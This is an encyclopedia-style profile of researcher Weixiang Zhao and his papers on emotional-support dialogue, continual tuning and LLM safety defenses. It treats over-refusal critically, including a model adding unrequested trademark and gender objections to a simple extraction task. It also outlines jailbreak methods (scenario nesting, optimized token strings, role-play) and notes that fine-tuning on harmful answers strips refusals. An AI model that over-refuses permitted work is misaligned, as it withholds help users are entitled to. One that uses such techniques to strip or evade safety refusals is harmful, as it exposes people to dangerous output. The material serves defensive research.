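# Weixiang Zhao: career and research on the safety of large language models

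## Training, coauthors and early work on emotional dialogue and continual tuning

Weixiang Zhao (赵伟翔) is a computer scientist who studies large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhao trained at the Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) in northeastern China, where the early papers dealt mostly with emotion in conversation. In January 2024 Zhao began publishing on how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Work on safety followed that May, covering how to make a model refuse dangerous requests and how ordinary changes to a model can weaken that refusal.

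### Education and collaborators

Most of the public information about Zhao's career comes from the September 2025 version of a personal homepage. It lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Northeastern University in China (2017 to 2021) and a doctorate at HIT, which Zhao began in September 2021 under Yanyan Zhao and Bing Qin and expected to finish in July 2026. It is unclear whether Zhao finished on time, as no public confirmation of the degree or announcement of a new post had appeared by early December 2026.

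Zhao did a short research internship at North Carolina State University in early 2020, then interned at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, from November 2020 to March 2021 and at Du Xiaoman, a Beijing financial technology company, from November 2023 to September 2024. In October 2024 Zhao became a visiting student at the National University of Singapore, supervised by Tat-Seng Chua and mentored by Yang Deng and An Zhang. Chua and Deng had coauthored Zhao's first safety preprint five months earlier.

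At HIT, Zhao was based at the Research Center for Social Computing and Information Retrieval (SCIR), a natural language processing laboratory. Its fields include sentiment analysis, text generation and dialogue systems, according to HIT's *Research Center for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics* (2021), whose title uses the center's newer name. Bing Qin is the center's director, according to HIT's faculty list. Of the other senior coauthors, Ting Liu is a vice president of HIT and Wanxiang Che is deputy dean of its Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Qin, Che and Yanyan Zhao all appear on HIT's list of the center's doctoral graduates, so Weixiang Zhao's advisors trained at the same laboratory.

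Three more HIT researchers are repeatedly listed after Zhao as coauthors. Yulin Hu coauthored both 2024 papers on continual tuning and nearly all the safety papers. Jiahe Guo and Xingyu Sui joined later, and by 2026 each was the lead author of papers that listed Zhao further down.

### Some basic terms

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Post-training is all the training that follows. It is usually fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a company's customer-service transcripts. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

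Safety alignment is post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. It can fail through a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a safety-aligned model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, perhaps by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because of the word "kill". In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute over-refusal to excessive safety and say it severely limits a model's usefulness. Several of Zhao's papers use the term "over-safety" for over-refusal.

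### Emotional support

In an emotional support conversation, a seeker brings a problem and a supporter tries to ease the seeker's distress. The supporter has to find out what is wrong, offer comfort, and at some point suggest something useful. The standard dataset, ESConv, labels each supporter turn with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or reflecting the seeker's feelings.

Earlier systems read the whole dialogue as one long string of words. Zhao, Yanyan Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *TransESC*, argued that this loses track of how each turn changes the situation. Their model builds a small graph over the most recent turns. Every turn has a state for its meaning, supporter turns also have one for strategy, and seeker turns also have one for emotion. Information passes first between states of the same kind, such as from strategy to strategy, and then between different kinds,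 so the seeker's emotion can influence what the supporter does next. During training, the model learns to predict each turn's keywords and its strategy or emotion from these states. It uses all of the states to write the reply.

On ESConv, TransESC chose the same strategy as the human supporter 34.7% of the time, against 31.7% for MISC, the best earlier system with a reported figure. Three annotators also posed as seekers and chatted with the models. They judged TransESC the better supporter overall in 64% of comparisons with MISC and the worse in about 18%. TransESC also led on automatic measures, except that GLHG, an older system, scored slightly better on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the text, and on one measure of variety. When Zhao and colleagues removed the components one at a time, removing the strategy states hurt performance most. Removing the emotion states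 had comparatively little effect, perhaps because the automatically generated emotion labels were noisy.

This paper already mentions safety, but only in its ethics statement. Zhao and colleagues write there that they are not trying to provide professional counseling, and that a safer system would have to detect users at risk of self-harm or suicide.

The 35% accuracy is low partly because the dataset records only one move where a good supporter could often have made several different ones. Training has the same problem. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, argue that fine-tuning on a single reference answer shows a system which strategy to use but not why the alternatives would have been worse. They propose generating the alternatives and scoring them.

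They do this with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each node in the tree is a possible turn of the conversation, consisting of a strategy and a reply that carries it out. The search repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the opening message, it follows the branch with the highest selection score, which combines the average reward so far with a bonus for branches it has seldom visited.
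2. It adds new nodes there, one for each available strategy, with scores from a language model that ranks strategies.
3. It plays the most promising one forward for a few turns, with one language model writing the seeker's lines and another the supporter's. A further model grades the result for empathy, information, human-likeness and choice of strategy.
4. It passes the grade back up the branch and updates the averages.

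Once the search ends, turns that scored above a threshold on a complete path become preferred examples, and low-scoring siblings become rejected ones. Zhao and colleagues then train on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method whose loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l)

Here r_w is the probability of the preferred turn under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and r_l is the same ratio for the rejected turn. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred turn relative to the rejected one, given the same conversation so far.

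The search produced 423 dialogues from 100 seed dialogues, with 14,383 utterances, more than half of them rejected examples. Evaluators who compared 100 pairs found the preferred reply better on strategy in 61% of cases and worse in 15%. The margin on empathy was narrower, at 46% to 33%. Length may confound these comparisons, since the preferred replies are about a quarter longer on average and raters may like longer answers. Zhao and colleagues report that training on these pairs beat ordinary fine-tuning on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which chose strategies more accurately and relied less on a few favored ones.

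The group has continued this research with two benchmarks in 2026. TEA-Bench, led by Sui with Zhao fifth of six authors, tests support agents that can call external tools for facts. ENPMR-Bench, led by Xing Fu with Zhao sixth of eight, tests whether an agent recalls the right things about a user when the user needs comfort.

### Learning a new task without losing the old ones

Between the two support papers, Zhao worked on catastrophic forgetting, a general problem with fine-tuning. Training a network on a new task changes the weights it used for earlier tasks, so its performance on those tasks can drop sharply. Researchers have used the term since the 1980s.

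*SAPT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn 15 tasks one after another. It builds on a common way to save computation, which is to freeze the model's original weights and train a small add-on module for each task. The module is usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Separate modules prevent overwriting but leave two problems. The task isn't identified at test time, so the model has to select a module, and training the modules in isolation prevents what is learned on one task from helping with another.

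SAPT uses one mechanism for both difficulties. Each module *i* has a key vector k_i, and a small network turns each incoming text into a query vector q. The match between query and key gives the module a weight:

a_i = exp(q·k_i / T) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / T)

The temperature T keeps the weights from concentrating too heavily on one module. The model then runs with the weighted blend of all the modules. During training, this lets the model use modules from related earlier tasks to learn a new one, while only the newest module, its key and the query network change. The same calculation determines the right blend at test time, which is why Zhao and colleagues call the attention "shared".

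The query network keeps changing as tasks arrive, so it may produce the wrong blend for an input from an earlier task. SAPT therefore also trains a generator for each task to create imitation inputs. While learning later tasks, it penalizes the query network whenever the weights assigned to these imitations differ from those saved when their original task was first learned.

SAPT reached a final average score of 51.5 on the 15 varied tasks of the SuperNI benchmark with T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, compared with 6.4 for plain sequential LoRA training. Its forgetting rate, the average drop from a task's best earlier score to its final one, was 0.9 points, against 33.4 for sequential training. Mixing in stored examples of old tasks gave an average of 35.4 and a forgetting rate of 16.9. On a second benchmark of 15 classification tasks, SAPT averaged 82.0.

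Most of the method's protection against forgetting comes from the penalty that preserves old weights, although the paper's title emphasizes shared attention. In the ablations, removing the penalty lowered the SuperNI average from 51.5 to 11.1, close to plain sequential training. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the shared attention, trained each module alone and had a separate selector pick one, the average was still 44.4, so sharing adds about seven points. According to the paper, the saved weights are averages over each task's test samples, which a deployed system would not have in advance.

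One listed limitation is that the store of modules grows with every task, which would take a lot of resources over hundreds of tasks. Another is that training still requires the boundaries between tasks to be identified. On balance, learning later tasks also did not improve performance on earlier ones.

In the other 2024 paper, *Both Matter*, Zhao, Li and colleagues returned to emotion. They wanted to improve a general assistant's emotional intelligence without making it worse at other tasks. They collected 88 existing datasets into EiBench, which covers 15 tasks in perceiving, reasoning about and expressing emotion. The survey *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) lists EiBench among the benchmarks for emotional intelligence in language models.

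Their method, MoEI, attaches eight small LoRA modules to the frozen model. A router looks at each input x and sets the strength of each module:

h = W₀x + Σ_i β_i B_i A_i x

W₀ is the original weight matrix, each B_iA_i is one module, and β_i is the strength that the router gives it. On emotional examples the router learns which modules help. On 5,000 general examples it learns to push every β_i toward zero, which leaves the original model to answer alone. For LLaMA-2-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues report these scores (higher is better):

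| Version of LLaMA-2-Chat | Emotion perception | Emotion expression | World knowledge | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 11.9 | 47.0 | 33.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.3 | 11.6 | 24.3 | 14.1 |
| Single LoRA module | 74.6 | 19.4 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| Single LoRA module, old data mixed in | 75.0 | 19.0 | 41.3 | 28.4 |
| MoEI | 76.9 | 21.0 | 46.2 | 35.6 |

Full fine-tuning reduced the world knowledge score to the level of guessing on a test with four answers per question. It also taught the model far less about emotion than a single LoRA module did, which suggests that the training run went badly and that comparing MoEI with it exaggerates MoEI's advantage. The single module is a fairer comparison. It scored almost as well as MoEI on emotion perception but lost ten points of world knowledge, while MoEI lost less than one. Training the router on general examples accounts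 for much of MoEI's smaller loss, because without that training the general reasoning score fell from 35.6 to 15.5.

The same problem arises in safety alignment, where developers want to add refusals without losing helpfulness, and anyone who later adapts the model wants to add a skill without losing the refusals. Zhao's later methods reuse some of the same techniques. SafePatching adds a small correction to a finished model, and AdaSteer varies the size of a correction with the input, much as MoEI's router does. In the 2024 experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, common sense and reading comprehension, but not whether a model tuned for empathy still refused harmful requests.

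### Publications and namesakes

The entry for "Weixiang Zhao" on dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, combines papers by several people. The journal articles from 2002 to 2011, on petroleum processing and chemical sensors, cannot be Zhao's, because Zhao began university in 2017. The papers from 2024 and 2025 on steganography (hiding messages inside images) are apparently by another namesake, since they share no coauthors with Zhao's known work and are not listed on Zhao's homepage. A 2020 paper on peer assessment fits, because both of Zhao's supervisors in North Carolina are coauthors.

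The homepage swaps the arXiv numbers of two preprints, "Lens" (on multilingual models) and "Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models". The numbers on dblp are correct.

Most of the papers with a venue appeared at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) or at EMNLP, a related conference. "Findings" is the companion volume for papers accepted outside the main program. The safety papers among them cover steering (AdaSteer), role-play (*Beware of Your Po!*), other languages (MPO), and agents that draw on memories of a user (*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*) or on their own past experience (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*). A journal article, *The Gains Do Not Make Up for the Losses*, evaluates attempts to make models safe by having them unlearn harmful knowledge. The CSAuthors bibliography's entry for Bing Qin dates it to February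 2026.

| Paper | Venue | Zhao's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| TransESC | Findings of ACL 2023 | 1st of 4 |
| SAPT | ACL 2024 | 1st of 9 |
| Both Matter (MoEI) | Findings of ACL 2024 | 1st of 8 |
| Beware of Your Po! | ACL 2025 | 1st of 11, equal with Hu |
| MPO | ACL 2025 | 1st of 11 |
| AdaSteer | EMNLP 2025 | 1st of 11 |
| Chain of Strategy Optimization | Findings of EMNLP 2025 | 1st of 12, equal with Sui |
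| The Gains Do Not Make Up for the Losses | Frontiers of Computer Science, 2026 | 1st of 8 |
| On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents | Findings of ACL 2026 | 1st of 11 |
| When Personalization Legitimizes Risks | ACL 2026 | 9th of 11 |
| TEA-Bench | ACL 2026 | 5th of 6 |
| ENPMR-Bench | Findings of ACL 2026 | 6th of 8 |

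## Editing a model's weights: SafePatching

Zhao's first safety paper, *Towards Comprehensive and Efficient Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), is about repairing models that are still prone to both jailbreaks and over-refusal after safety alignment. It sets three aims for the repair: fewer successful jailbreaks, less over-refusal and no loss of general ability. The first two conflict, since the easiest way to stop a model from answering harmful questions is to make it refuse more of everything. The paper's method, SafePatching, pursues all three aims using only harmful questions and answers. Several rival methods also need general examples to protect the model's other abilities, which makes training more expensive.

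The preprint came out in May 2024. The main results below are from a revision that December, and some experimental details are from the first version.

### Two patches from the same examples

In SafePatching, a patch is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Earlier research had found that such a difference works roughly like a portable skill that developers can add to a model or subtract from it. SafePatching makes two patches from one set of harmful question-answer pairs. The May experiments used 1,385 pairs, covering 14 categories of harm, from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels. For the jailbreak tests, Zhao and colleagues instead used 1,381 examples of successful attacks by ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in a scenario.

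The safety patch comes from gradient ascent. Ordinary training makes the example answers more likely, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse. If θ stands for the model's weights, x for a question and y for its harmful answer, training minimizes

L_GA = (1/|D|) Σ_(x,y) Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_<i, θ)

over the set D of harmful pairs, where y_i is the answer's i-th token (a word or part of one) and y_<i is everything before it. This quantity falls as the harmful answers become less likely. The patch is the resulting change in the weights:

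P_S = θ_GA − θ

For the patch against over-refusal, Zhao and colleagues flip the sign of the loss, which turns it back into ordinary fine-tuning, now on harmful answers:

P_O = θ_GD − θ

Fine-tuning of this kind removes a model's refusals. The reasoning is that a model with no safety training answers nearly everything, so it doesn't over-refuse. But P_O makes the model willing to answer harmful questions as well as harmless ones. The rest of the method is meant to add enough of P_O to correct over-refusal without undoing the safety patch.

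### Thinning, ranking and merging

SafePatching first goes through the weight changes in each patch, randomly keeping each one with probability p and setting the rest to zero. Zhao and colleagues set p to 30%. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning changes far more weights than it needs to, so a small random fraction of the changes can preserve most of the effect while altering the original model less.

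Thinning alone would weaken the patch, so the method divides the remaining changes by p, the probability of keeping each one. Suppose fine-tuning raised ten weights by 0.06 each, for a total of 0.6. If p is 0.3 and thinning keeps three of the changes, the total drops to 0.18. Dividing each remaining change by 0.3 raises it to 0.2, which restores the total to 0.6. For any single weight, the expected change is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.06, the same as before thinning.

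Next comes a ranking by SNIP score, a measure that researchers introduced in 2018 for deciding which weights to prune from a network:

S(W_ij) = |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

Here W_ij is one weight and L is the fine-tuned model's loss on a harmful example. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, and the method averages this estimate over all the harmful examples. A weight scores high when it is large and the loss is sensitive to it.

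The method then lists the top a% of weights for the safety patch and the top b% for the over-refusal patch (3% and 2% in the experiments) and takes the difference set:

I = I_S(a) − I_O(b)

These are the weights that matter for safety and are not on the over-refusal list. SafePatching always keeps them and fills the rest of the 30% at random, so a weight on both lists is not guaranteed to be kept. This equation covers only the safety patch. The paper gives no formula for the over-refusal patch, but it plots a difference set for each patch, so the over-refusal patch presumably uses the reverse, I_O − I_S.

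Finally, the method adds both thinned patches to the original weights:

θ_new = θ + (α P̃_S + β P̃_O) / p

The tildes mark the thinned patches. Raising α makes the model safer but more prone to over-refusal, and raising β does the opposite. According to Zhao and colleagues, only these two settings need adjusting for each new model.

The averaging argument holds only for weights kept by chance. Those in the difference set are always kept, so dividing by 0.3 makes their changes more than three times as large as fine-tuning made them, before α and β are applied. When Zhao and colleagues kept only these few weights, general ability was preserved best, but neither safety nor over-refusal improved much.

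The weights that matter most for over-refusal are concentrated in the lower layers and in attention, the component that relates words to one another, while those that matter most for safety are mostly in the middle layers, in the feed-forward blocks that process each position separately. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for an existing explanation of over-refusal, that models overreact to alarming words and fail to detect the intent of the question.

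### Results on LLaMA-2

The main tests use LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. "Seen" attack success is measured on prompts from the training data, and "unseen" on new ones. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and OKTest has 300 harmless questions containing harmful words. Three human annotators judged the refusals on both. MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversation, which GPT-4o grades from 1 to 10. All other columns are percentages for which lower is better.

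| Version of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Attack success, seen | Attack success, unseen | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.00 | 21.00 | 8.00 | 4.67 | 6.01 |
| Safety patch only | 11.25 | 7.00 | 10.67 | 12.80 | 5.88 |
| Over-refusal patch only | 81.00 | 86.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.76 |
| Both, by task arithmetic | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.33 | 8.40 | 6.08 |
| Both, without random thinning | 8.00 | 8.50 | 8.33 | 6.40 | 5.78 |
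| Both, keeping shared weights instead | 10.75 | 10.25 | 6.67 | 4.80 | 6.03 |
| SafePatching | 7.25 | 7.50 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 6.14 |

SafePatching cut successful attacks by about two thirds and reduced over-refusal. The rival methods generally improved one and worsened the other. ROSE, which suppresses words the model would favor under a harmful instruction as it generates text, lowered the attack success rate to 1.00%, but the model then refused 43.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. ROSE also took about twice as long to generate each token, whereas a patched model runs at its original speed.

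The MT-Bench gain is small and seems to come from the drop in over-refusal. In one example, a user asked the model to list the people, companies and places in a news article about a car factory. The original model's response began with objections that "Gigafactory" was a Tesla trademark and that the question assumed the chief executives were men. The patched model produced only the list, and the grade given by GPT-4o rose from 8 to 10.

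The difference set adds almost nothing to jailbreak resistance. Task arithmetic, which scales the two patches and adds them, was tested with the same random thinning. Its attack success rate is the same as SafePatching's on unseen prompts and a quarter of a percentage point higher on seen ones. The difference set mainly reduces over-refusal. On XSTest, the over-refusal rate is 3.33% for SafePatching and 7.33% for task arithmetic, a difference of about ten prompts out of 250.

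Even that gap is uncertain, because an appendix table gives SafePatching's XSTest rate as 7.60%, which would put it slightly behind task arithmetic and barely ahead of the original model. Two appendix tables also have identical rows for three rival methods, which looks like a copying error. SafePatching still does better on OKTest, at 2.33% against 8.40%, so the claim about over-refusal may well be correct, but the evidence for it is weaker than the main table suggests.

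The full method resists seen attacks better than the safety patch alone (7.25% against 11.25%), which is also odd, because it adds a second patch that is trained to remove refusals. The enlarged changes in the difference set may explain this.

### Repeated patching and other models

Developers will rarely patch a model just once, so Zhao and colleagues also ran three rounds of patching in a row, the first on drugs and weapons, the second on animal abuse, and the third on misinformation. Each round used only its own harmful examples, which risks the forgetting that SAPT was built to prevent. Averaged over the rounds, the rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails fell from 24.76% to 8.38%, the refusal rate on XSTest fell from 8% to 4.33%, and the MT-Bench score stayed level at 5.99.

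Plain gradient ascent reached a lower harmful rate, 3.10%, but refused 27% of XSTest prompts and scored only 2.65 on MT-Bench. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant meant to be more stable, produced no harmful answers but refused 99.47% of the harmless prompts.

The December revision adds LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-1.1-7B. Zhao and colleagues report that SafePatching achieved the best balance on all three, though only Gemma improved on its original MT-Bench score. The May version includes a weaker result for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 23.08% to 4.32% on the direct requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, but only from 12.34% to 11.02% on BeaverTails, the source of the training examples.

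### Limits and misuse

Neither version tests a model larger than 13 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit as well as the lack of tests in specialized fields. The "seen" scores partly measure how well the model learned its training data, so the "unseen" scores are the better guide. More importantly, nobody designed the attacks to defeat SafePatching. An attacker who can query the patched model can search for prompts that work on it specifically, and one who has its weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing. The preprint shows how easily refusals can be removed, since the over-refusal patch alone raised attack success from 24% to 81%.

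In the May version's broader impact statement, Zhao and colleagues warn that malicious users might still exploit safer models for disinformation or fraud, call for safeguards and monitoring, and mention the privacy of user data. The statement does not mention that anyone using the method has to build an unsafe model along the way.

### Does unlearning make models safer?

Gradient ascent on harmful text is a form of machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. In a companion study, *The gains do not make up for the losses*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning improves safety without side effects. They built a benchmark, MUBench, from 18 datasets: four of harmful requests, two for over-refusal and 12 for general ability. They also tried ten jailbreak methods, including handwritten scenarios, encodings, foreign languages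 and algorithmically optimized prompts.

Previous evaluations had counted blank or irrelevant replies to harmful questions as successes. MUBench counts only a meaningful refusal, on the grounds that an assistant that replies with gibberish is not much use to anyone. The study covers seven unlearning methods on three models. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Unlearning method | Attack success (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | MT-Bench |
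|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.28 | 8.00 | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.25 | 98.67 | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 12.51 | 99.67 | 3.55 |
| Ethos | 22.13 | 57.20 | 4.27 |
| Task vector | 25.64 | 46.00 | 4.17 |
| NPO | 39.32 | 54.80 | 4.07 |
| SKU | 52.29 | 8.88 | 5.25 |
| RMU | 52.61 | 8.00 | 5.06 |

Every method that noticeably reduced successful attacks also made the model refuse at least 46% of the harmless prompts. RMU and SKU, which add training terms to protect general ability, left the model about as helpful as before and about as easy to jailbreak. Scores on the mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning changed much less than scores on MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues think this suggests that unlearning damages how a model expresses itself more than what it knows.

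The training data contained no refusals, yet the models learned to refuse more. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues plotted the model's internal states for prompts that the original LLaMA-2 refused and for prompts it answered. The two groups formed separate clusters. After gradient ascent, harmful prompts moved toward the refusal cluster, and so did the harmless XSTest prompts. RMU did not move either set of prompts. This may also explain why unlearning brought large safety gains only on LLaMA-2, the only one of the three models trained on human preferences. Mistral and Vicuna perhaps had no well-formed refusal region to move prompts into. AdaSteer, Zhao's next defense, works on these internal states directly.

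Zhao and colleagues also argue that the drop in jailbreaks shows that unlearning erases harmful knowledge. But their plots fit a simpler explanation, because a model that refuses 98.67% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones will resist nearly any jailbreak, whether or not it has forgotten anything. Showing erasure would require getting past the refusals and checking whether the knowledge is still there. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) surveys the limits of unlearning more broadly and identifies areas that may need other approaches.

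The study does not include SafePatching, and its scores are not comparable with the preprint's. The same original model scores 4.96 on MT-Bench in one and 6.01 in the other. But SafePatching's safety patch also comes from gradient ascent, so it probably works by the same shift toward refusal, and the second patch probably counters that shift for harmless prompts.

### Later patches

SafePatching seems to have remained a preprint. Zhao's homepage listed no venue for it in September 2025. *Recent advances in attack and defense approaches of large language models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2027), a review in an advance issue of *Frontiers of Computer Science*, cites it as a preprint. By late 2026, the models used to test it were several generations old.

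Newer work also uses a small add-on for safety, but of a different kind. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a patch of 50 "virtual tokens", which are vectors placed in front of the user's text and trained on the answers of a safer version of the same model.

Two 2026 papers focus on models that have lost some of their safety through later fine-tuning. *TRACE* trains one patch per base model, freezes it, and reuses it on every later checkpoint. It also compares rival methods more carefully than SafePatching does, varying the strength of each from weak to strong until safety or usefulness reaches an extreme, so that no method does worse merely because of one badly chosen setting.

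*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch small enough to load and unload like any other add-on module. It is a rank-1 adapter, so each matrix of changes is the product of two vectors. One of its comparison methods, RESTA, adds a full-size safety patch at half strength. This resembles the task arithmetic that nearly matched SafePatching against jailbreaks. The evaluation measures safety, over-refusal and capability separately, the same three aims that Zhao and colleagues set in 2024.

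## Steering a model's activations: AdaSteer and AlphaSteer

SafePatching changes a model's weights once, before anyone uses it. Zhao's next two defenses leave the weights alone and change the model's activations while it runs. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to it:

h' = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. To make a model refuse, researchers usually compute v as a difference of means, subtracting the average activation for prompts the model answers from the average for prompts it refuses. This works because refusal, like many other concepts, corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space.

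Choosing λ is difficult. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, added a refusal vector at a fixed strength to LLaMA-3.1-8B. The steered model resisted every jailbreak in the test but answered only 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. With a smaller λ, the model would answer more harmless prompts but resist fewer attacks. An earlier method, CAST, turns steering on only when a prompt's activation looks harmful. In the same tests, CAST also turned steering on for math problems, and the model scored zero on both math benchmarks.

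### Two directions and two coefficients

AdaSteer, published at EMNLP 2025, sets the strength separately for each prompt. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, start from two differences of means, where μ is the average activation of a group of prompts:

d_RD = μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmful, answered)

d_HD = μ(harmless, answered) − μ(harmful, answered)

The first is the rejection direction. It compares two groups of harmful prompts, so the difference should reflect refusal and not subject matter. The second is the harmfulness direction, which compares only prompts that the model answers. Despite its name, it points away from harm, so prompts with a higher position along it look safer. Each group's average comes from only 15 prompts for LLaMA-3.1, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 5 for Gemma-2.

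AdaSteer then measures where a new prompt lies along each direction, using the activation at the prompt's last token:

pos_RD = (h − μ(harmful, answered)) · d_RD

pos_HD = (h − μ(harmful, answered)) · d_HD

Zhao and colleagues describe two regularities. According to their "Rejection Law", the further a prompt lies on the negative side of the rejection direction, the more steering it takes to make the model refuse. According to the "Harmfulness Law", the further a prompt lies on the positive side of the harmfulness direction, the more it should be steered toward an answer. Two straight lines turn the positions into coefficients:

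λ_r = w_r · pos_RD + b_r

λ_c = w_c · pos_HD + b_c

To fit the first line, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model answered and recorded how much steering produced a refusal. For the second, they took harmless prompts that the model refused and recorded how much steering in the other direction produced an answer. They then adjusted both lines on a validation set, which included four popular handwritten jailbreaks, and put upper and lower limits on the coefficients. The final formula applies at every layer and token:

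h' = h + λ_r v_RD + λ_c v_HD

These are averages for prompts that the original LLaMA-3.1 answered. ReNeLLM is the scenario-based attack from the SafePatching tests, and GCG appends a string of tokens found by automated search.

| Prompts | pos_RD | λ_r | pos_HD | λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (jailbreak) | −65.07 | 0.13 | −25.55 | −0.11 |
| GCG (jailbreak) | −26.36 | 0.08 | −17.01 | 0.01 |
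| XSTest (harmless) | −40.65 | 0.08 | 18.36 | 0.32 |

A ReNeLLM prompt is far on the negative side of the rejection direction, so it gets a fairly strong push toward refusal. Its compliance coefficient is negative, which reverses the compliance vector and adds to that push. An XSTest prompt gets a weaker push toward refusal and a large one toward compliance. The GCG row shows why one direction isn't enough. GCG and XSTest prompts get the same rejection coefficient, 0.08, and only their positions on the harmfulness direction distinguish them.

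Two of the published coefficients look wrong. The paper gives AIM, a role-play jailbreak, an average λ_r of −0.21, but the listed limits for λ_r are 0.08 and 0.22, and AIM's position should give it a value near the upper limit. The minus sign is almost certainly an error. XSTest's λ_c of 0.32 is harder to explain, since the listed upper limit is 0.25.

"Law" is also a strong word for the second regularity. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that on Qwen2.5, jailbreaks and harmless prompts have similar positions on the harmfulness direction. The fitted slope for that model is negative, so prompts that look safer by this measure get less compliance steering, whereas under the law they should get more.

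### Results and ablations

The main tests use seven kinds of jailbreak, each built from 100 harmful requests. Compliance is the share of harmless prompts that get a full answer, averaged over XSTest and OKTest. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's, so a score of 50 means no change in quality. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Version | Defense success | Compliance | AlpacaEval |
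|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Original | 38.14 | 94.40 | 50.00 |
| | AdaSteer | 91.86 | 97.85 | 50.01 |
| | No rejection vector | 39.57 | 98.55 | 50.70 |
| | No compliance vector | 91.57 | 74.35 | 45.72 |
| | Reversed rejection vector for compliance | 92.14 | 95.20 | 47.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 41.43 | 95.00 | 50.00 |
| | AdaSteer | 91.71 | 91.10 | 48.36 |
| | No rejection vector | 46.00 | 96.55 | 48.82 |
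| | No compliance vector | 92.86 | 79.60 | 36.37 |
| | Reversed rejection vector for compliance | 87.43 | 90.55 | 48.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 30.29 | 86.25 | 50.00 |
| | AdaSteer | 85.86 | 92.80 | 48.28 |
| | No rejection vector | 56.57 | 88.65 | 49.99 |
| | No compliance vector | 92.14 | 90.15 | 33.08 |
| | Reversed rejection vector for compliance | 91.43 | 96.60 | 46.00 |

AdaSteer beat all six rival methods on average defense success. The closest were ROSE, with 79.86% on LLaMA-3.1, and Surgical, which steers with a refined refusal vector, with 79.00% on Gemma-2. ROSE scored only 2.80 on AlpacaEval. AdaSteer also reduced over-refusal from 5.60% to 2.15% on LLaMA-3.1 and from 13.75% to 7.20% on Gemma-2.

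There are exceptions. Defense against GCG on Gemma-2 fell from 90% to 86%. On Qwen2.5, over-refusal rose from 5.00% to 8.90%, nearly all of it on OKTest, where compliance dropped from 94% to 87%. (One table in the paper puts that 87.00% under XSTest, but XSTest has 250 prompts, and no whole number of them makes exactly 87%.)

The original LLaMA-3.1 row also has an error, since its seven scores average 44.57, not the printed 38.14. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, reprint the row with 22 instead of 67 for the low-resource-language jailbreak, which brings the average to 38.14. The mistake is therefore probably in the score of 67, not in the average.

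The method also worked on other sizes of Qwen2.5, raising defense success from 23.86% to 80.29% on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.57% to 93.71% on the 14-billion one.

### One line instead of two

AdaSteer appears to move activations along two different lines, but its printed formulas don't. The rejection vector v_RD is simply d_RD. The compliance vector is

v_HD = d_RD d_RDᵀ d_HD

The last two factors multiply to a single number, c, so v_HD is just c times the rejection direction. The steering at each layer then reduces to

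h' = h + (λ_r + c λ_c) d_RD

On this reading, the harmfulness direction helps determine how far the activation moves but doesn't affect the line it moves along. For the vector to make the model more likely to answer, c must be negative. Zhao and colleagues check the sign by trial and flip the vector if it doesn't increase compliance.

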